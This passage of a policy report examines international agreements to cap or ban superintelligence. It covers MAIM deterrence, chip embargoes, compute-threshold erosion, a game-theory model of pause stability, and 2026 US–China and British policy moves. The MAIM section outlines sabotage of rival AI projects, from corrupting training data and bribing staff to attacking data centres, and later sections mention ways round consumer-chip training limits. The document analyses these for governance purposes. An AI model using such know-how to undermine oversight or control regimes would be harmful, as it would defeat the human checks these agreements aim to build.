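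Bombing might do more lasting harm to an AI project if an embargo were already in place. A holdout with 40,000 imported H100s could lose about $1.2 billion worth of chips and have no way to replace them. But members would have to act before training finished, because someone could copy a finished model's weights and take them elsewhere.

Most treaties leave all this unsaid, but Scher and colleagues state it explicitly because they think the threat is central to their agreement. They want the threat to deter even a government that thinks it would benefit from superintelligence. But air strikes on data centres might also give holdouts a new reason to want nuclear weapons, as the attacks on Iran may already have done.

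### Threatening to disable a rival's project

*Superintelligence Strategy*, which Dan Hendrycks wrote with the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang, describes a form of deterrence that needs no treaty. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the "mutual assured destruction" of the Cold War. If one country seemed close to an AI that would let it dominate the others, or that might escape its control, its rivals would disable the project. Each country would expect this, so none would find such a project worth starting.

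A rival would begin by spying on the developers. Then it could secretly sabotage training, perhaps by bribing an employee to corrupt the data or by making chips fail more often. If that didn't work, it could openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply, first with malware and then with missiles. The most extreme step would be to threaten things unrelated to AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* considers missile strikes probably unnecessary. It also argues that defence would be impractical, since nobody can currently protect a data centre above ground from hypersonic missiles, and building one deep underground would take three to five times as long as usual.

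Unlike a nuclear power, which threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone will notice, a country under MAIM has to strike before any attack, based on what its spies report.

Critics, including analysts at RAND, an American research institute, and at MIRI, doubt that governments could do this reliably. Suppose that one suspicious project in 20 is a real attempt at superintelligence, and that intelligence agencies recognise 90 percent of the real attempts but wrongly flag 5 percent of the rest. Out of 1,000 suspicious projects, they would flag 45 dangerous ones and about 48 harmless ones. Even with agencies this accurate, a government that attacked every flagged project would be wrong more than half the time.

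*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that governments could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections instead of relying on spying. It suggests that AI systems could examine a rival's code on site and report only whether the project broke the agreed limits. This is reasonable, but the scheme would then depend on the same inspections that an agreement would need, and a rival that refused them might only be protecting unrelated military secrets.

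Another criticism is that nobody has said exactly what would justify an attack. The main concern in *Superintelligence Strategy* is AI that does all the research needed to build its successors. Developers already use AI for some of their research, and there is no obvious point at which this becomes a project that runs itself. Waiting for clearer evidence could be dangerous. If automation made research ten times as fast, as in the paper's example, a year's progress would take about five weeks. Rivals would therefore have to attack before they were sure they needed to.

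The paper recommends that governments explain their escalation ladders to each other in advance. This would reduce misunderstandings about what an attack meant, but it wouldn't settle what triggers the first attack. A compute threshold is much easier to define, which is an argument for combining the threat with a written agreement.

Critics also fear that sabotage would lead to war. The paper proposes developing better cyberattacks, so that missiles are less necessary, and building data centres far from cities. It adds that training runs often go wrong by themselves, so a victim might not realise that anyone had attacked it. This would reduce the risk of retaliation but also weaken deterrence, because a government that blames bad luck has no reason to give up. Secret sabotage can still delay a project, as Stuxnet did.

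Nuclear powers don't always respond to attacks with nuclear weapons. When Ukraine damaged Russian bombers at their bases in June 2025, Russia responded with conventional weapons. But Ukraine was already at war with Russia, and the bombers were a small part of Russia's nuclear forces. An attack on a project that a government considered essential to its survival might provoke a very different response, and there is no close precedent.

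### Three kinds of holdout

How well these tools work depends on where a holdout gets its chips and how much harm it can do in return.

| Tool | Poor state without chips | Rich state with imported chips | Nuclear-armed power that makes its own chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access, money and protection | Strong | Fairly strong | Weak |
| Chip embargo | Very strong | Slow, because existing chips keep working | Weak |
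| Sanctions | Strong, but may hurt ordinary people most | Strong if it depends on trade | Expensive for members too |
| Sabotage or attack | Rarely necessary | Possible, and an embargo prevents rebuilding | Could start a major war |

A poor country with a few hundred smuggled chips would pose little danger. It could cause more trouble by offering land and electricity to foreign companies that wanted to avoid the rules, as some small states register ships for owners who want lighter regulation. An embargo would also defeat this plan, because the companies would have to import their chips. Members could then offer the country a supervised data centre, which would probably be worth more to it than the rent from those companies.

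A rich country could buy its chips before the agreement took effect. With 50,000 H100s, it could match Grok 4's training run long before the chips wore out, so members couldn't just wait for them to fail. Members could stop supplying spare parts and software updates, call their engineers home, and threaten the country's trade. Rich countries without large armies usually depend on another country for protection, which gives their protectors influence over them.

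Members might still lack the political will to act against a government that refuses to join. The United Arab Emirates has hosted American forces for decades and runs some of its AI projects with American companies. The United States might be slow to punish such a country, just as it put other interests ahead of non-proliferation when dealing with Israel, India and Pakistan.

Neither the embargo nor the threat of attack would have much effect on China or the United States. Both have enough chips to continue developing AI for years, and both could retaliate against an attacker and veto sanctions in the Security Council. Scher and colleagues concede that the Council's permanent members, and other countries with large economies and armed forces, would join only if the agreement suited their interests. In practice, members could offer such a country only the assurance that its rivals would accept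 the same limits, perhaps backed by a mutual threat of sabotage.

An embargo on advanced AI chips would still work against North Korea, Pakistan and India, which have nuclear weapons but don't make these chips, even if attacking them was too dangerous. Russia is in much the same position, since its best factories use methods that leading chipmakers introduced about two decades ago. If the United States and China both joined and enforced the embargo, no nuclear-armed holdout would have its own supply of advanced chips. If either refused, the other members could do little about it.

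### The fairness objection

India refused to sign the NPT partly because the treaty created two classes of member, which Indian officials called nuclear apartheid, and partly because neighbouring China had nuclear weapons. Brazil made a similar complaint about the treaty for three decades before it joined in 1998. Most governments disliked the inequality and signed anyway, which suggests that an unfair agreement can attract members but has to offer them more than a fair one would.

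The resentment has not gone away, largely because the nuclear powers promised to negotiate towards disarmament and still have thousands of warheads. In 2017, 122 countries voted to adopt a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear power has joined. A government invited to give up advanced AI while the leading countries kept theirs "for the time being" would have good reason to ask how long that would be.

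Hatz reports that Emery-Xu and colleagues see the same danger in AI proposals that rely on a club of advanced states, because these could deepen global inequality. She also discusses Boudreaux and colleagues, who doubt that a multilateral agreement is likely until the major powers share an understanding of what makes AI stable and see a benefit in collective restraint. Meeting those conditions would help bring in the major powers, but other governments would still want to know what they would gain by joining.

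Many of these governments have said they want more AI. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution, with more than 140 sponsors, that called for helping developing countries build up their AI capabilities. Middle powers, which have some influence but no hope of matching the United States or China, also worry about being dictated to. In January 2026 Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, urged them to act together, arguing that a country negotiating alone with a great power is in a weak position.

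The MIRI draft would give them grounds for this worry. The United States and China could amend the agreement by themselves, while other members could only make recommendations. A country leaving the agreement would have to give 12 months' notice and then surrender or disable its larger chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. A cautious government might prefer not to join an agreement that others could rewrite and that it could leave only by giving up this hardware. The strict exit terms stop a country from collecting chips as a member and then leaving to build superintelligence, but they also make the decision to join harder.

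Some middle powers have more to bargain with than others. The Netherlands, South Korea and Japan could weaken an embargo by refusing to take part. Scher and colleagues expect that states with "specific leverage over AI development" might get seats on the executive council. Brazil and Nigeria have no such leverage, so they would probably have to negotiate as part of a larger group.

The Montreal Protocol dealt with a similar division more generously. It gave developing countries ten extra years to meet its main limits and half the seats on the committee that runs its fund, so richer countries can't decide alone how to spend the money. An AI agreement could use a similar committee, but it couldn't allow the same delay. Ozone loss depends on the world's total emissions, so a few late countries did limited harm, whereas ten extra years of unrestricted AI development in one capable country could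 defeat a cap on superintelligence.

A cap that also applied to the leaders would remove the most obvious unfairness, though they would still have most of the chips and votes. Under a two-tier deal, the leaders could set dates for sharing particular models and amounts of computing power. The NPT sets no date for disarmament, and its members have argued for more than 50 years about whether the nuclear powers are keeping their promise.

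## How long could an agreement last as AI becomes cheaper to build?

Training an AI model of a given ability takes less and less computing, so breaking an agreement's training limit might require a data centre in the first year but only a university department's computers a few years later. How long an agreement could last depends on how fast the computing requirement falls and what members are willing to do about it.

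### Why catching up gets cheaper

Developers keep finding ways to train better models with the same amount of computing. In 2022 DeepMind trained Chinchilla, which had a quarter as many weights as its earlier model Gopher, on more than four times as much data. The two training runs used about the same amount of computing, and Chinchilla did better on most tests. DeepMind published the method, so every other developer could use it.

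Computing also gets cheaper as chips improve. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* puts the long-run fall in its price at about 30 percent a year, though the chip shortage of 2026 has interrupted the decline. If the compute needed to match a given model fell threefold in a year and the price of computing fell by 30 percent, the cost of matching that model would fall by a factor of 4.3 (3 ÷ 0.7).

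Followers also learn from the leaders' finished models. In January 2025 DeepSeek trained several small models on about 800,000 examples, most of them worked answers from its large model R1. It reported that a model with 32 billion weights performed better after training on these examples than after large-scale trial and error. The cost of training the small model didn't include what DeepSeek had spent on R1.

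### How fast the compute for a given ability falls

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) found, from more than 200 test results for language models built between 2012 and 2023, that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, or fell nearly threefold a year. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that it fell about sixfold a year, with wide uncertainty, and MIRI estimated between 16-fold and 60-fold a year.

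Most of the difference probably comes from what each group measured. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predicted the next word in standard collections of text, which captures improvements in pre-training but not in post-training. Post-training has made recent models much better at mathematics and programming. Epoch AI combined scores from many tests, so its figure includes some of those gains. MIRI measured how little compute a later model needs to match an earlier model's score. The later developer can copy the earlier one's methods and sometimes train on its model's answers, as DeepSeek did with R1. Developers also tune small models to well-known tests, which makes the compute needed seem to fall faster than it does.

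As long as leading companies keep publishing strong models, MIRI's question is the right one for an agreement. If they stopped, the slower estimates might be a better guide, although those also draw on years when researchers published freely.

Suppose a secret project needs 1,000 H100s today to train a certain model in a month. The table shows how quickly the number of H100s needed would fall.

| Yearly fall in compute | Time for a hundredfold fall | Time until 16 chips are enough | Chips needed after five years |
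|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 years | 3.8 years | 4 |
| 6-fold | 2.6 years | 2.3 years | Less than 1 |
| 16-fold | 1.7 years | 1.5 years | Less than 1 |
| 60-fold | 1.1 years | 1 year | Less than 1 |

The MIRI draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, so this project would fall outside monitoring within four years, even at the slowest rate.

These figures probably exaggerate what a tiny site could do. Ordinary training methods take about 16 bytes of memory per weight, so four H100s, which have 320 gigabytes in total, can hold a model of only about 20 billion weights. A rate of improvement measured on large models may also be too high for small ones, because some important improvements work fully only at large scale.

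Nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would take, or therefore when a cap would stop preventing one. Suppose, for illustration, that it would take 10^29 FLOP with today's methods, 100,000 times the MIRI draft's limit. If better methods cut the compute needed threefold each year, it would fall to the limit in 10.5 years. It would take 6.4 years at a sixfold yearly cut and 4.2 years at a 16-fold cut. If the starting figure were ten times higher, the cap would last only about two years longer at the slowest rate and less than one year longer at the fastest. The rate of improvement therefore matters more than the starting figure, unless that figure is wrong by a very large factor.

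### The frontier gets more expensive

Existing models get cheaper to match, but each year's best model costs more to build. Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of the biggest training runs had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects that the number of notable models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP will rise from 10 by 2026 to over 200 by 2030. A two-tier deal with its limit at 10^26 FLOP would have few models to supervise at first and many within four years, unless the deal slowed the growth.

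If the compute needed to train a model of a given capability fell threefold each year, a country with a hundredth of the leaders' compute could match today's best model in 4.2 years. But if the leaders kept quadrupling their training compute every year, roughly as they have for a decade, by then they would be using more than 300 times as much as today. The country would have a far better model than it has now but would still be a long way behind.

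The rising cost of building frontier models protects members if they mainly fear losing a military lead. It does little if they fear a particular ability, such as designing a pathogen, because a model with that ability is dangerous even if someone else has a better one.

### Gan's model of a pause

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, calculates how long two rival countries would have reason to keep a pause. In the model, one country is six months behind the other. The follower's monthly progress is *a* + *δG*, where *a* is progress from its own research, *G* is the gap in capability, and *δ* is the share of the gap that the follower closes each month by learning from the leader, which Gan calls learning diffusion. If the leader stops and *a* stays constant, the follower catches up after ln(1 + *δG*/*a*) ÷ *δ* months.

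As the gap closes, the follower has less left to learn from the leader, and near the end it has to rely on its own research. This is how a six-month lead can protect a paused leader for 12 months. These figures, from the AI Futures Project, imply that the follower at first gets about four-fifths of its progress from the leader.

Now suppose that both countries agree to pause. Neither does research to make its AI more capable, so the gap stays the same, but both keep adding chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that the speed of research rises with the square root of computing power, so research capacity doubles every year. A follower that starts cheating later has the same gap to close but more computing power, so it catches up faster. It would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated from the first day, 8.61 months if it started after a year, and 5.74 months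 if it started after two years.

The leader has to discover the secret project and restart its own work before the follower catches up. Gan calls the time available for this the response window. In the main example, restarting takes no time, so the window equals the catch-up time.

Gan then calculates how reliable inspections must be to deter cheating. Each country gets 2.5 from a successful pause and 1.0 from a race. A country that cheats without being stopped gets 3.2, and one that is caught in time ends up in a race. If *p* is the chance of catching a cheat in time, cheating is worth 1.0*p* + 3.2(1 − *p*) on average. Complying is at least as good as cheating when *p* is 32 percent or more.

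That 32 percent is harder to achieve in a shorter window. If the window halves, inspectors need to find hidden projects twice as fast, which costs twice as much in this model. Each country gains 1.5 by pausing instead of racing, so neither will pay more than 1.5 for monitoring.

| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Cost of enough monitoring | Value of pausing after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
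| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | 0.70 |

The value of a pause with enough monitoring falls to 1.0, the same as each country gets from racing, at month 18.9, when the window has shrunk to 6.89 months. After that, racing is worth more, so the countries no longer have a reason to keep the agreement.

Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to month 31.8 of the planned 36-month pause. By then, too little time is left for a cheater to catch up before the leader restarts on schedule. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement can't begin. If the leader needs two months to restart its research, cooperation lasts only until month 10.9.

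The two countries could also agree to do equal amounts of safety research and let inspectors check it. Gan estimates that this would cut the risk of catastrophe during a 36-month pause by about a third. Pausing then becomes more valuable and cheating less tempting, so cooperation lasts until month 25.5.

Gan describes the calibration as illustrative, and the dates shouldn't be read as forecasts. The model's values for survival and control aren't based on evidence, and it covers only two countries. Small changes in the assumptions also change the result a lot. A follower with as much compute as the leader, but still six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months, which is too short for an agreement to start at the assumed cost of monitoring.

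The agreement can also be weaker if a race would be very dangerous. In an example from the AI Futures Project, full-speed development has a 75 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. At that level of risk, the leader would rather stay paused than restart, even after catching the follower cheating, so its threat to restart isn't believable. The threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research has made a race less dangerous. Under these assumptions, cooperation works from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

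A cheat may gain less by catching up than the model implies. In the main calibration, a follower that overtakes the paused leader still finishes second once the leader restarts on schedule, because the follower then has nobody left to learn from and its own research is only about an eighth as fast as the leader's. Catching up is decisive only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for example in a war.

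However, a 32 percent chance of catching a cheat is a low standard. It makes cheating unprofitable, but a government that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 percent of the time. Members who thought one success could kill everyone would want much better odds. By Gan's formula, cutting a cheat's chance of success to 10 percent at the start of the pause would take six times as much monitoring. That would cost each country about 5.2, more than three times what it gains from the agreement.

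Plan A's pause would last five years, from 2035 to 2040, so it would need considerably better terms than Gan's main example. In the model, the catch-up time shrinks only because of new chips. Better training methods would presumably make it shrink faster.

### Would a pause slow the followers down?

All the estimates of yearly improvement come from a period when companies were competing to build better models and often published what they learned. A pause would remove much of the money for this work and much of the material that followers copy.

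If making frontier research a crime cut effort to a tenth of its earlier level, the high end of the guess in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, and progress slowed in proportion, a hundredfold fall would take 42 years instead of 4.2 at the slowest estimated rate. This is probably too hopeful, because researchers would give up their least promising ideas first. If a tenth of the effort instead produced about a third of the progress, the relation Gan assumes for computing power, a hundredfold fall would take about 13 years at the slowest rate and about five at MIRI's lower figure of 16-fold a year.

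In Gan's model, secrecy also helps, but only by a few months. Halving the rate of diffusion increases the time a follower needs to catch a paused leader from 12 months to 14.9. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter increases it to 13.5 months.

But followers would keep the methods and open-weight models already published, and they could use those models to help with research.

Plan A would require companies to publish their research. Followers would get each new method immediately, but companies would have less reason to fund methods that their rivals could use for free. Regulators would also have to slow this research directly, because a company might still gain from being the first to use a method.

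Diffusion might slow even without an agreement. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* says that many strong open-weight models already cost more than $100 million to train, and that companies probably wouldn't give models away if they cost $10 billion. If companies stopped releasing open models, followers would have to rely more on their own research, and an agreement that banned new open-weight models would ban something companies had mostly stopped producing.

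### Lowering the limits

Members could lower the compute limits as methods improved. Scher and colleagues allow for changes to the thresholds after the agreement takes effect. They expect models trained at the limit to become more capable, perhaps much more, even before then. Their limit of 10^24 FLOP is already close to the compute used to train some strong models. They estimate that OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B took about 5×10^24 FLOP. If the compute needed to train an equally capable model fell threefold each year, a developer could match it within the limit after about 18 months.

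At that rate, members would have to cut the limit to about 4×10^21 FLOP within five years to hold ability constant. That much computation costs about $8,000 in chip time today and is enough to adapt a published model to a new language. If members lowered the draft's approval threshold in proportion, a developer would need approval to train on a single H100 for much more than a day. Within two and a half years, the largest unmonitored cluster would have to shrink from 16 H100s to one.

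An agreement that began by restricting a few companies would by then restrict universities, hospitals and small businesses. Each reduction in the limit would need new negotiations, and would often affect people doing harmless work that had been legal the year before. Members might reasonably delay lowering the limit as methods improve, because the first limit leaves a wide safety margin, but they would be using up that margin without knowing how large it was.

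### Making fewer chips

In Gan's model, the catch-up time would stop shrinking if the stock of chips stopped growing. When computing power doubles every three months instead of six, cooperation ends at month 10.9 instead of 18.9.

Only a few companies make AI chips, so a production cap would be easier to enforce than most rules about software. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests inspecting factories and working with Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, which make chip-design software, to check that new chips aren't faster than the agreement allows.

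Limiting the supply of new chips would be expensive, because businesses want them to run existing models as well as to train better ones. Plan A avoids this expense by letting computing power grow in monitored data centres.

Even a severe cap on chips would only partly offset better methods. If the computing power needed to build a given AI system fell threefold each year, halving a country's chips would offset less than eight months of improvement. Members could also dismantle the machines that make advanced chips, so that rebuilding the industry would take years if the agreement collapsed. But a government with a hidden stockpile would then have a larger advantage, at least until its chips wore out, because nobody else could quickly add computing power.

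### Restricting research

A cap on compute alone would probably stop being much use within about a decade, and possibly much sooner, unless superintelligence takes far more compute than the example above assumes. This is why the MIRI draft also restricts research. It would ban some research and control other research, which could continue under monitoring. The ban would cover research that makes frontier AI more capable. It could also cover work that would help people evade inspection, such as ways to train one model across many scattered computers.

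Inspectors could look for the results of forbidden research as well as the research itself. The paper proposes testing models for unexplained gains in ability. If a model did much better than its declared compute and known methods could explain, its developer would have to account for the difference. Reviewers could also read papers on controlled subjects before publication. These checks would work on companies and universities that declared what they were doing, but a secret government project wouldn't submit its models or papers.

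The boundary between safety and capability research would be hard to draw, and the verification paper leaves open where it should lie. Some research makes AI both safer and more useful. For example, training on human judgements of a model's answers began partly as a way to make AI follow people's intentions, and it also helped turn language models into commercial products. A strict ban would stop some of the safety work that the pause is meant to make time for, while a loose one would let developers describe capability research as safety research.

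Restrictions like these would also be a serious loss of freedom for people who had done nothing dangerous, and MIRI thinks they might have to last for decades. They could become easier to enforce with time, because after 20 years many of today's experts would have retired or moved to other fields, and few students would have replaced them. But AI systems that can do the research would still be usable, so members would also have to keep those systems from spreading.

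### When ordinary computers start to matter

Plan A relies on tracking AI chips, which works only while phones and laptops are too weak to replace them. The plan would have governments act if production of consumer hardware were heading for about twice its current level. They could limit production through tradable permits or require chips that can't train AI. According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, production would reach that level in the mid-2030s at current growth rates, or sooner if AI caused an economic boom.

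Plan A estimates that a frontier training run would take 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers, but that figure is based on today's methods and today's frontier. If the computing needed to train a given model falls threefold each year, matching the same model in five years would take only 0.02 to 0.04 percent of today's devices, or perhaps one or two million out of several billion. Conficker, a computer worm that appeared in 2008, infected several million machines. Training on hijacked computers would still be very slow and awkward because they exchange data over ordinary internet connections, but a project of that size would no longer need a government's help.

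Gaming computers would be a more practical substitute. Nvidia's best gaming cards perform roughly a fifth as many operations a second as an H100, so about 20 of them would match the four H100s that in five years could do the work of today's 1,000-chip site. Members could ration the cards or make manufacturers block AI training on them. Nvidia tried something similar in 2021, when it slowed cryptocurrency mining on some of its gaming cards. Within weeks it had accidentally released software that removed the limit from one model, and by mid-2022 miners had found a way around it on most of the others.

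## Do governments want such an agreement, and what do its opponents propose instead?

In early December 2026, the American and Chinese governments were talking about AI safety, but neither had publicly proposed an agreement on who may build advanced AI. Legislators in Britain and the United States had introduced bills to ban superintelligence, without their governments' support. Of the measures in the table, only the American chip rule both has legal force and slows the spread of AI, and the United States imposed it on its own.

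| Measure | Does it bind anyone? | Does it limit the spread of advanced AI? |
|---|---|---|
| US–China AI dialogue, September 2026 | No | No |
| US–China understanding on military AI, November 2026 | No | No, it concerns use |
| White House accord with AI companies, September 2026 | No | No |
| Britain's proposed "Manchester Compact" | No, nobody has signed it | Slightly, if it keeps AI from "bad actors" |
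| British bill to ban superintelligence | Only if Parliament passes it | Within Britain |
| American bill to ban superintelligence | Only if it becomes law | At home, and abroad through export controls |
| American chip rule, November 2026 | Yes, chip suppliers | Yes |

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in May 2026 to start an official dialogue on AI. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries would draw up best practices "to make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models" (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*). That is a non-proliferation aim, but it covers terrorists and criminals rather than other governments.

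In September the two governments formally announced the dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical except that the American one has "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese one has "AI". Trump thinks the word "artificial" makes the technology sound fake and has told his officials to write "super" instead, so the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" is about AI in general. He told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that "We will only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. He probably meant AI in general rather than the uncontrollable system that MIRI wants to ban, but he added that he wouldn't "rein it in", so he is unlikely to accept a cap of any kind.

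Before the next summit, Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release. He also warned against illusions about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Neither account mentions how compliance would be checked. Three days before the meeting, the United States issued its new chip rule, which China's foreign and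 commerce ministries opposed.

The incident channel resembles the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in June 1963. They signed a partial ban on nuclear tests less than two months later and opened the NPT for signature in 1968. The hotline didn't produce those treaties, but the sequence suggests rivals can begin with a modest step. In 1963, however, both governments already wanted a test ban and had been negotiating one for years.

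### A voluntary accord and a British proposal

On 29 September Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI in which the companies promised internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit reported that the accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". It might make American companies more careful, but it doesn't apply to Chinese companies or to governments.

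The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants something broader. On 30 November he proposed that the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, agree a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* says that under the compact, people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should disclose risks and report incidents, independent experts should check on them, and AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors. None of this would require anyone to stop building more capable models.

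The planned summit is on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. The United States and China belong to the G20, which makes it a more useful forum than a meeting of like-minded allies. But the G20 works by consensus, and Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president (Associated Press, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026). Taiwan, which makes most of the advanced chips, isn't a member.

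### Two bills to ban superintelligence

Alex Sobel, a Labour member of the British parliament, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September. ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, wrote the bill, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. The bill defines an AI system as superintelligent if it could seriously damage British security by making the authorities ineffective.

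Under ControlAI's published draft of the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, anyone who deliberately or recklessly works towards superintelligence could go to prison for life. The draft also bans work on automating AI research. If a developer's model becomes clearly better at hacking or manipulating people, a court would presume that the work carried a substantial risk of leading to superintelligence. Models often get better at hacking because developers make them better at programming, so the draft could stop much of today's ordinary frontier work even though it sets no compute threshold.

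That would matter to Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London. But the draft covers only work done substantially in Britain, so the company could probably continue by moving the work and its management abroad. The draft also requires the government to seek a worldwide ban, including measures to induce other countries to join, and to convene ministers from several countries at least once every six months. The government could fulfil its duty to seek a ban even if no other country agreed to one.

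British ministers declined to support the bill but said they were considering narrower measures (Figueiredo 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). More than 70 members of both houses then asked Burnham to reconsider, but the government replied that a ban wasn't the right approach (Stan 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Parliament had scheduled a second reading for 13 November, but bills from individual members rarely become law. This one was unlikely to get much further, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

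The government used something close to premise 3 when it rejected a separate proposal for an emergency "kill switch". A spokesperson said that blocking models in Britain "would not prevent them being developed or misused elsewhere", according to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (2026). That is true, and it is a fair objection to relying on a British law alone, but not to an international agreement. Two months later Burnham was asking for such an agreement, though a much milder one.

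Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented the American bill on 23 September. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The bill defines superintelligence more broadly than MIRI does, including any AI that exceeds human abilities in most domains, whether or not it could destroy humanity. Offenders could face 20 years in prison, which the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* compares to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

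The American bill would also make it national policy to pursue international agreements and to use export controls against superintelligence abroad. The United States has far more to bargain and threaten with than Britain, so the same ban would matter much more if Congress passed it. Passage looks unlikely for now. The Los Angeles Times thought the bill had little chance in a Republican Congress. Republicans suffered setbacks in November's midterms, but Trump could still veto it.

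### Why the leading countries hesitate

The five nuclear powers asked other countries to give up weapons that the five kept for themselves. A cap on AI, however, would require the leaders in AI to stop building more capable models while each new model was still bringing in customers.

Leading powers have occasionally agreed not to build something. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which allowed each side only a very limited defence against the other's missiles. It lasted 30 years, until the United States withdrew. But missile defences were expensive and earned nothing, and each side expected the other to respond to them by building more missiles, so neither government thought it was giving up much. An American president who agreed to cap AI would be giving up a lead over China and a large source of economic growth, in return for protection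 from a danger that he might not believe in.

China is behind, so a cap that held both countries at the same level might suit it better, but it would still have something to lose. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that nearly all of China's models are open source, and that China is using them to embed its technology in other countries. They think Beijing would see pressure to restrict these models as an attempt to hold China back. American officials want to protect their advantage in chips, so each government would find it easiest to accept limits on what the other does best.

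The United States and China would each benefit if everyone else held back. American chip controls follow this reasoning, since they try to slow China down without slowing American companies. The two governments also share an interest in keeping other countries from catching up, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear weapons in the 1960s. A two-tier deal that restricted other countries more tightly would therefore be much easier for Washington and Beijing to accept than a cap on everyone.

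Companies are less united against regulation than their commercial interests would suggest. The Los Angeles Times reports that in September Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI all wanted more government oversight than Trump did. A company that slows down alone loses customers to its rivals, but a rule that slows all of them hurts each one less. Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed laws that would include independent testing and ways to manage the speed of development, according to IBTimes UK. He was asking for slower development, not a ban, and an American law wouldn't slow his Chinese competitors.

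### The case for a ban

Campaigners for a ban say a government would give up nothing valuable by agreeing to one. According to a guest commentary published by RUSI, a British defence think tank, "no state has an interest in any actor developing" superintelligence. Unlike a nuclear bomb, which its owner can control, a superintelligence that nobody could control would threaten the country that built it as much as any other. Sobel told Parliament that it would be like a rogue power inside Britain's data centres. If that's right, a ban protects each country from its own developers as well as foreign ones, and a government should want it even if some others refuse.

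The commentary proposes that Britain ban superintelligence at home first and then build a coalition of states. It argues that the country's AI Security Institute, which tests companies' models with their consent, can't protect anyone from a superintelligence once somebody has built it. In an article for PoliticsHome, Sobel adds that waiting increases the danger, and he wants Britain to put the subject on the agenda of its G20 presidency. He says that more than 125 parliamentarians now support ControlAI's call for binding rules on the most powerful AI.

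Campaigners differ on how long a ban should last. *A Narrow Path* (2024), by ControlAI founder Andrea Miotti and several colleagues, proposes that governments prevent superintelligence for 20 years and use the time to build institutions that could manage it. The Future of Life Institute's statement of October 2025 calls for a ban until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be built safely and the public strongly supports it. The second version is harder to negotiate because either condition might never be met, so a government that joined would be agreeing to an indefinite halt.

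Some of the people building AI share the campaigners' fear. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September that he thought there was more than a 10 percent chance of AI killing everyone within ten years. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the Sanders bill. This makes it harder to dismiss the fear as ignorance of the technology, though it doesn't prove that the danger is real.

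The weak point in the campaigners' argument is the claim that no state has an interest in superintelligence, which is true only if the builder can't control it. A government that put the chance of losing control at 5 percent might consider the risk worth taking, particularly if it expected a rival to take it too. Campaigners therefore have to convince governments that the risk is too high before an appeal to self-interest can succeed, and so far they haven't convinced the US government.

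### Safety rules without a bargain

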